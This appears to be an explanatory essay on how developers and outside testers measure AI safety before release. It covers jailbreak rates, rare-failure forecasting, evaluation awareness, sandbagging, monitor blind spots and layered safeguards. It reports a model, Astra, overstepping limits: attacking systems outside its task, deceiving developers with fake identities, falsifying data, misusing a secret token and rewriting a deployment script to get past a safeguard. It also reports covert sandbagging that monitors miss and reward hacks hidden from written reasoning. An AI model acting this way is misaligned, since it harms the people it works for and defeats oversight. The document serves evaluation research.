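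Real scenarios do differ a lot. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios and none did in the other 24.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how such averages behave. For any one item, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Attempts on the weak items succeed early, and after that the average depends on the strong ones. If enough items have a tiny p, the average approaches 100 per cent as a power of k, which is much slower than exponentially. The group found both patterns in data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals.

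Measuring the rate for each item separately helps less than one might expect. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 jailbreak attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and tried to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Putting each request's measured rate into the formula gave an average error of 12.04 percentage points, and the prediction was too low in nearly every case. This method assigns a success rate of zero to any request for which all 100 attempts failed, although by the rule of three the true rate could be almost 3 per cent. The group then fitted a curve to the spread of rates across all the requests, which allows for rates too low to show up in 100 attempts, and the average error fell to 1.66 points.

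Two models that look equally safe after one attempt per request can differ after many. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent and Qwen to 63.9 per cent. A sign-off document should therefore state the number of attempts per request alongside any failure rate.

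There are two further reasons to be cautious about the 8.5 per cent. First, attacks on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the figure's precision depends more on the number of scenarios than on the 1,810 attacks. With 40 scenarios, about as many as in the earlier competition, the margin of error could be as wide as 9 percentage points for Astra and 14 for Sol. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the comparison between them is less uncertain than their separate rates. Second, the attacks were already months old when OpenAI released Astra in September. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition in June, July and August, and real attackers will have kept learning.

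### Why hard tests don't give the rate in use

None of these figures estimates how often a model will fail for ordinary users, because the testers chose the test cases for their difficulty. Results from Dziemian and colleagues show how much this kind of selection can raise the failure rate. They collected 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them again on all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5 per cent of attempts in the open competition and 2.5 per cent of the selected ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 8.5 to 45 per cent.

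Even the lower figures are not real-world rates. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that most attackers lack. The researchers also could not measure what share of the emails and web pages that agents read contains an attack.

The failure rate in use depends on three numbers: the share of uses that are hard cases, the failure rate on those, and the failure rate on everything else. A test made up of hard cases measures only the second. Suppose a model is used a million times a day and fails on 10 per cent of hard cases. If one use in 10,000 is a hard case, the model will fail on about 10 of them a day. If one in 100 is, it will fail on about 1,000. OpenAI says it built its main safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

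This way of choosing cases also distorts comparisons with older models. An old model fails some prompts by chance, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If testers collect the prompts it failed, a new model of the same quality will probably do better on them. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its jailbreak tests, where it expected earlier models to score low because attackers had designed the prompts to beat those models.

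A small change in the instructions can affect the measured failure rate as much as the choice of cases. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The rate in use will depend partly on how carefully customers write their instructions, so neither 12 per cent nor 0.4 per cent is the rate to expect.

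Tests based on ordinary use give a better estimate. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this predicted rates of misbehaviour after release better than a method based on deliberately difficult conversations. The Codex comparison used the same approach on 54,218 tasks, and neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity. Even that many tasks cannot rule out very rare failures. By the rule of three, such flags could still occur as often as once in every 18,000 tasks.

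### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They relied on the fact that a model's answers vary at random. A prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer one time in 100,000. The group calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and it carries information even when every answer in the test was safe. The forecast has four steps:

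1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

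If the line is log(share) = a × score + b, the forecast score for the worst of n prompts is −(log n + b)/a. For example, let p be the worst prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer. Suppose p is one in a million for 1,000 test prompts, and the line implies that log p halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Halving log p is the same as taking the square root of p, so the worst of 10,000 prompts would produce a harmful answer one time in 1,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 3 times in 100. The test would have shown no failures, but users would still find a prompt that produces harmful answers fairly often.

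The group tested the method mainly on Claude models, with computer-generated prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes it tried, 72 per cent were. The forecast was too low, which would falsely reassure a developer, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

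These results hold only if the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts after release and attackers do not adapt to the model. To save computing time, the group mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many different words. The group also never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in prompts, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have taken too much computation.

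Angell and colleagues dealt with the problem of the single sentence by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They pushed a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sampled from it, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took at most a tenth of the usual number of samples. They then used estimates for 30 per cent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. However, this was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second group of requests was little more than twice the size of the first and both contained rewordings of the same 309 originals.

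The method of Jones and colleagues did badly on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real prompts with toxicity labels to forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

Forecasting rare failures by extending the trend in the highest test scores can go wrong in two ways. The scores may not follow a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that the model handles differently from the rest. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones, no forecast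 from the common prompts can work.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 and about 60. They have tried it only on models far smaller than frontier systems, and they warn that a model could learn to score well without becoming safer. In one of their experiments, the score measured only whether a reply began with a secret password, so they had to check separately that the trained model wasn't revealing the password later in the reply.

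## Whether behaviour in tests will carry over to real use

Even a precisely measured failure rate describes a model's behaviour only under test conditions. That behaviour can change with the difficulty of the task, the wording of the instructions and any sign that somebody is checking. A developer therefore needs a reason to think that good behaviour in a test will continue after release.

OpenAI's most striking evidence of good behaviour in GPT-6 Astra came from a honeypot test, which offers a model a decoy it has no permission to attack. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. ExploitGym requires a model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. For the honeypot test, the testers selected some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second flag, the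 decoy, in the systems surrounding the test. Stealing the decoy took about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4 per cent of these cases. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3 per cent of cases.

OpenAI warns that the zero result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" in real use. The test had only two planted services, both in unusually hard hacking challenges, and ran with the cyber safeguards switched off, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

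### A similar test with a different result

Astra did less well in AISI's simulated hacking challenges. Internet access seemed to be on by accident, and Astra targeted systems outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. AISI had based the test on recent cases in which models attacked real open-source software projects. The challenges were difficult, and earlier attempts at them had failed. Other language models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk.

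OpenAI reports that Astra wrote malicious code as a contribution to an unrelated project, created fake identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. AISI closely examined a group of runs in which Astra was especially likely to exceed the limits of its task. Astra considered those limits in every run and often broke them anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

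AISI's and OpenAI's tests both combined a very hard task with a tempting target that was off limits, but Astra attacked in 12 per cent of runs in AISI's test and in none in OpenAI's. Astra may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning the general rule. It may have recognised OpenAI's target as a decoy, or attacked in AISI's test because it had worked out that the targets were fake.

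### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can bias a test result in either direction, since a model may behave better than usual if it expects to be graded, or more carelessly if it thinks the situation isn't real.

The second possibility makes AISI's result harder to interpret. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about real networks. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits, so a model that behaves badly only when it concludes it is in a simulation is safe only if that conclusion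 is reliable.

Apollo Research couldn't fully trust a good result from its tests of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 per cent at maximum effort. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

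A simple model shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a model always behaves well in the share of runs, a, in which it suspects a test, and misbehaves at a rate f in the others. Then:

measured rate = (1 − a) × f

If Astra suspected a test in half of the runs, its true rate of falsifying data would be about 0.34 per cent instead of 0.17, still about a hundredth of Sol's. To be as bad as Sol, Astra would have to suspect a test in about 99.5 per cent of runs. This is possible because all 10,000 runs used the same basic scenario, so a model that could recognise it once might recognise it nearly every time. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the share of runs in which testers find suspicion there is a minimum.

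A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. In the honeypot test, most of Astra's metagaming seemed to concern whether the task was intentionally impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot worked. OpenAI had another model read the reasoning and judge whether metagaming had led to the good behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement is an interpretation of text and can't establish cause.

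An experiment can come closer to showing cause by changing what the model believes. *Why do models task game*, a study of models that pursue a good score at the expense of the intended task, did this with DeepSeek v4 Pro and found that the model's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability affected whether it gamed the task. This doesn't show that Astra does the same, but it gives the concern some experimental support.

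### Whether training has taught the test

A model can also do well on a test because its training covered very similar situations. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, did not find Astra's near-zero rates encouraging. In remarks quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, he compared the results to whack-a-mole, saying that OpenAI might have suppressed particular behaviours while leaving the underlying drives in place.

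OpenAI replies, in effect, that it didn't train Astra on honeypots built to match this test. It penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and wanted to see whether that training would carry over. It also built two more tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them.

| Behaviour at maximum reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | When OpenAI built the test |
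|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a honeypot | 55.4% | 0% | After the Hugging Face incident |
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% | After Astra's training |
| Looks for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | After Astra's training |

The last row may be the most reassuring, even though it shows Astra's worst result. Astra's failure rate was about 70 per cent lower than Sol's on a test that didn't exist during training. If OpenAI had only suppressed a few known failures, Astra should have done little better than Sol in unfamiliar situations. The training seems to have had a general effect that carries over imperfectly to new situations.

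This argument has limits. Building a test after training ensures that the model wasn't trained on those exact tasks, but it could still have been trained on many similar ones. The test of warnings also dealt mainly with low-stakes situations. AISI's result, in which Astra attacked outside software projects, fits Greenblatt's explanation better. Together, the tests give good reason to think that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol, but much less reason to think that it does so everywhere.

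### Weak elicitation and sandbagging

Testers can also miss bad behaviour because they never create the conditions that produce it. AISI found one such condition by accident when it misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat. AISI reports that it eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. If the task had been solvable, the model might have solved it, and AISI would not have learned how persistent it was.

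Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to deal with because the model itself causes the weak result. OpenAI tested whether Astra and Sol could sandbag by telling them to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but only a small minority of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

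That finding shows what Astra can do on request, not that it underperformed in its real capability tests. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, has expressed strong concern that Astra is sandbagging on some safety-related tasks. However, AISI found that Astra never sabotaged AI safety research unprompted in its tests and very rarely refused to help. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, because deliberately poor research can look like an honest failure.

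Sandbagging threatens some findings far more than others. A model can't fake a working attack on a browser by trying less hard, so sandbagging can't explain the Critical finding for cybersecurity. OpenAI's decisions that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement are more vulnerable because they assume the model tried. Astra scored 0.528 on the biology task where it came closest to the warning score, almost the same as Sol's 0.529. The simplest explanation is that Astra is no better than Sol at this task, but a model that was holding back could get the same score.

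### The tested version and the released one

Outside testers often work on a model that is still changing. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a near-final version too. This is a practical compromise, because testing the final version delays the release. The last changes are usually small, but a developer has to check that they haven't altered the behaviour that was tested.

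Test results may not carry over if the product differs from the system tested. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces, with email, web browsing and sales software, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. It then added the product's default instructions on when to stop and ask for approval. The rate of unwanted outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for one model, Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for another, Astra. A customer who removed those instructions would therefore have made Sol much riskier, but Astra only slightly so.

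A new product can create situations that the original tests did not cover. At the end of September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents powered by Astra that work for long periods and handle many tasks. OpenAI repeated several of the earlier alignment tests with simulated time limits of up to a year, and the results hardly changed. Astra looked for ways round warnings in 15 to 17 per cent of runs at every time limit.

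OpenAI also wrote a new test in which an agent does one task, then several related ones, and then a final task. What the agent is allowed to do often changes along the way without anyone saying so. Monitors flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. It would have missed this problem if it had only rerun its old tests, because they didn't include long chains of work.

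Mistakes in the test setup can be as misleading as changes to the product. On 22 September, nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on its health tests because it had misconfigured the tests.

### A simulation of ordinary work

OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol on 54,218 Codex tasks avoids some of these problems because it starts from real work by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI kept each past conversation as it was, restored the files, and had each model produce a new final turn. Another language model supplied the software tools' responses and could run code in the restored workspace.

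Astra received about 53 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, but it still received 34. In one flagged case, a staff member asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a service's secret access token and used it without permission to read Slack messages. In another, a safeguard blocked it from deploying unreviewed code, so it changed the deployment script to make an exception. Despite its lower overall count, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

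To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time. It would have done so about 50 per cent of the time if it couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly convincing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness Astra put in writing doesn't explain its better result. However, Astra might have noticed flaws in the simulation without mentioning them, and Sol, as the weaker model, might not have been the best judge of what Astra would notice.

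The simulation is much less informative about public use. OpenAI presents it as an extra signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it. OpenAI's staff mostly do legitimate work on their employer's systems. Outside users include beginners who can't spot a dangerous action, companies with unusual permissions and people who want to cause harm. They also use Astra for many things besides coding.

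Even for coding, the simulations also can't show what happens when Astra makes a questionable choice early on and then builds on it for hours, because each one replaced only the final turn of a conversation that other models had shaped. The comparison with Sol may well hold up outside the company, but a launch document shouldn't present the rate of serious flags in the simulations, 0.063 per cent of tasks, as the rate customers can expect.

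### When written reasoning leaves things out

Many of these tests rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between its actions. Testers search it for signs of awareness, and OpenAI's monitor used it to judge the coding tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such monitoring as promising but possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their development decisions would affect it.

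Google has since published an example of how training can spoil the evidence. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. These shortcuts are known as reward hacks, ways to get a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

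- Language about hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent.
- Features of its solutions that are typical of hacks rose by 26 per cent.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose hacks also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126. Those mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the runs were small and larger models might respond differently.

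Avoiding that mistake may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet it still found a substantial fall in monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, and it also needs to write less. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the 31-minute estimate too high.

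Monitors that saw both the model's actions and its reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. Most failures to detect misconduct came from tests in which people had told Astra to avoid detection. These failures matter most where intentions are hard to infer from actions, as with sandbagging. An attempt to delete a database, by contrast, is visible in the action itself.

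It also affects the comparison on coding tasks. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious misconduct, it would have had to miss more than half of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference. OpenAI could test this by having people inspect a random sample of unflagged runs from both models, including the files and commands as well as the reasoning. The sample would need to be very large because serious misconduct is so rare.

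The problem is also wider than one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI and first author of the 2025 paper, said publicly after Astra's release that the approach currently has no good substitute.

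### What makes the evidence stronger

Tests that a developer builds after training give better evidence than tests it used while improving the model, so readers need to know which is which. OpenAI clarified this for Astra's alignment tests on 9 September, six days after the release. New tests are more useful if they differ from the old ones in setting as well as wording. If a model respects a blocked command in a coding task, a private file in an office task and an unguarded server in a hacking challenge, that is better evidence of a general habit than passing three versions of the same challenge.

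Testers can also vary one condition at a time. When AISI changed one part of its instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell from 60 to 2, which showed that Astra's conduct depended heavily on how clearly AISI stated the limits. A similar experiment could vary the evidence that an environment is simulated. If misbehaviour stayed the same, evaluation awareness would be a less likely explanation for the original result. AISI was running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI published its card.

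Where possible, testers should score what the model did and use its reasoning as additional evidence. Apollo did not need to interpret Astra's motives to check whether it had changed data labels. People still need to read the flagged cases. In the tests for dots, an automated grader reported one attack on the honeypot, but manual review showed it was a false alarm. After release, a developer can compare its predictions with what its monitors find in real use, keeping in mind that those monitors have the same blind spots.

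Outside testers bring different assumptions, and AISI's test revealed behaviour that OpenAI's honeypot had not. But their independence can't make up for too little time or access. Apollo had three days with Astra, only two of them with its reasoning visible, and never saw Sol's reasoning. AISI couldn't finish testing how easily monitors could follow Astra as an agent. In its long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries it expected were missing. Outside results would be stronger evidence if testers had the final version, the full reasoning of both the new model and its predecessor, and enough time to follow up a surprising result before the launch.

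## Testing whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough

A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because it is too weak to cause a serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. OpenAI can't make this argument about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, so it needs what the paper calls a control safety case, an argument that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low even though the model is capable of the harm.

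OpenAI wants its safeguards to cover two risks. A criminal might use Astra to attack well-defended systems, or Astra might break into something on its own while working for an honest user. OpenAI relies on trained refusals, automated filters and account bans to stop criminals. It relies mainly on training to prevent unauthorised actions by Astra. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions provides a second layer of protection against those actions.

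### The bare model and the full system

Some of OpenAI's tests use the model without the filters and account checks that surround it in a product. In one, OpenAI gave Astra a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyber prompts (95 per cent interval 88.4 to 94.4), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0 per cent (53.9 to 64.1).

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but some of it comes from using prompts designed to beat earlier models. The choice of prompts can make a large difference. Sol refused only 10.3 per cent of the jailbreak prompts about severe biological threats, but it scored 94.3 per cent for safe answers on another set of severe biology prompts, drawn from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use.

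Astra might also have learned to recognise the attackers from its training, so OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cyber prompts overall, so it must have refused at least 83 per cent of those from the unfamiliar attacker, even if it refused every prompt from the familiar one. Astra's resistance therefore extends beyond the attackers it trained against.

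Real attackers can respond to a refusal, which a test with fixed prompts doesn't capture. OpenAI therefore ran a second test with attackers that read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several turns. These attackers were new to Astra and quite unlike the ones in its training. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. It did better than earlier models.

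Testing the bare model shows how much protection would remain if the other safeguards failed, but a developer has to test the full system to find out what an attacker would face. When OpenAI did this, known cyber jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, where Astra had scored 100 per cent when tested for capability. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks and found some that got the system to help with exploits. It added fixes and kept testing them.

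Four outside companies also attacked the full system and reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria cover how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much of the model's ability remains afterward. A narrow attack, or one that makes the model much less capable, could therefore succeed without meeting them. But the testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could see which stage of the system had blocked them.

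Full-system tests should also measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, since a system that refused everything would pass a test that only counted refusals of harmful requests. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, gave Astra's protected version a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol, but also wrongly refused 4.7 per cent of the harmless ones, up from about 1 per cent.

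### A safeguard that barely helped Astra

OpenAI's "confirmation policy" is its set of default instructions on when to ask for approval. Detailed results from OpenAI's simulated workplace tests show which unwanted outcomes this one safeguard made less common.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
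| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by 57 per cent but Astra's by only 12 per cent. With the policy, Astra made fewer unauthorised transactions but was no less likely to send private data where it shouldn't go (data exfiltration).

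The small differences for Astra may be due to chance. OpenAI published these rates without the number of runs. If runs are independent, a developer would need only about 150 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, but about 30,000 of each to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. The rise from 4.3 to 4.5 per cent is likewise no reason to think that the policy causes leaks.

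The policy has a weak effect on Astra, probably because OpenAI had already trained the model to be careful with consequential actions. Even without the policy, Astra would then avoid most of the mistakes that the policy prevents in Sol. The remaining leaks may be cases where Astra fails to identify that it is exposing private information, so it doesn't ask first.

The policy removed 57 per cent of Sol's failures. If it had done the same for Astra, the failure rate would have been about 1.4 per cent, but the measured rate was more than twice that. Developers therefore need to measure a safeguard again on each new model.

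### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Developers usually stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the potential benefit with ten protections that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

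Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Suppose two layers fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact rate at which both fail on the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the two rates is correct only when ρ is zero. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) used several language models as judges to decide whether to block each of 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a company's database. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. Multiplying their miss rates gives 1.1 per cent, but they both missed 5.2 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation, ρ, of about 0.43.

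Suppose a model fails to refuse 8.5 per cent of jailbreak prompts, as Astra did in the cyber test, and a hypothetical filter misses 10 per cent of the same prompts. If the two layers fail independently, both will fail on 0.85 per cent of the prompts. If their failures have a correlation of 0.43, also a hypothetical figure, both will fail on about 4.4 per cent, five times as many. A developer that only tested the layers separately couldn't tell which figure was closer to the truth.

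Layers may fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Yang found that difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess joint failures, depending on how it was measured. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters to "decorrelate" them. This is sensible, but Yang's result suggests that separate training alone doesn't justify assuming that they fail independently.

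Yang got a better result by pairing one of the judges with a different kind of safeguard, a filter that matched fixed patterns in the text. The filter alone missed 13.4 per cent of the actions, and the pair missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent you get by multiplying their separate miss rates. Yang doesn't claim that the two are independent, because the sample was too small to establish it. The filter also did poorly on unfamiliar work, missing 53 per cent of dangerous actions in a set that mostly concerned cloud computing and similar systems.

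Yang then added rules for cloud systems, which reduced the filter's misses by a fifth. The extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed, so the combined system didn't improve, though a developer that tested only the filter would have reported progress.

How a developer counts referrals to a human reviewer can matter just as much. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those actions counted as caught and 9.8 per cent if they counted as missed. A referred action should count as caught only if someone will be there to stop it in time.

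None of the attackers in this experiment adapted to the safeguards. A real attacker would look for the cases that every layer misses, so the joint failure rate could be much higher than 5.2 per cent. This is a strong reason to have red teams attack the whole system instead of calculating its strength from that of each layer.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

Residual risk also depends on how long attackers keep trying, so even a reliable joint failure rate isn't an estimate of it. An attacker who gives up after an afternoon is much less dangerous than one who keeps trying for six months. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) therefore measure safeguards by how much extra time they force an attacker to spend. The group includes researchers from AISI, and the safety case is for an imaginary developer.

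The attacker in their threat model is a novice with less than $30,000, who must spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. The developer measures the safeguards in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers from the protected assistant. The developer records the time they spend and grades each answer against what the unprotected model would give.
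3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time whenever the system would have banned a red-teamer, so that real bans don't keep interrupting the search for weaknesses.
4. The developer combines the results into a curve of the extra time, E(r), that an attacker needs to get r requests answered.

Measuring the effort needed to jailbreak a system can reveal differences that a pass-or-fail test would miss. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed fortyfold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, so all of them would have failed a test of whether a jailbreak existed.

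The next stage turns effort into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers persist, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected harm in a year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once for a world without its assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm that the launch would add. Clymer and colleagues get the success curve for the protected assistant by stretching the curve for the unprotected one:

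p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected model. For example, if an attacker needs four weeks of work with the unprotected model and another four to get past the safeguards, the chance of success after eight weeks is the same as it would have been after four weeks without the safeguards.

Suppose Fernhill, the imaginary company with the ransomware problem, expects 100 attempts a year and finds that its safeguards double the time an attacker needs. Its experts supply the other figures:

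| Number of gangs | Time before giving up | Success without Fernhill's model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 weeks | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 40 | 12 weeks | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 26 weeks | 5% | 30% | 11% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.9** | **7.5** | **2.3** |

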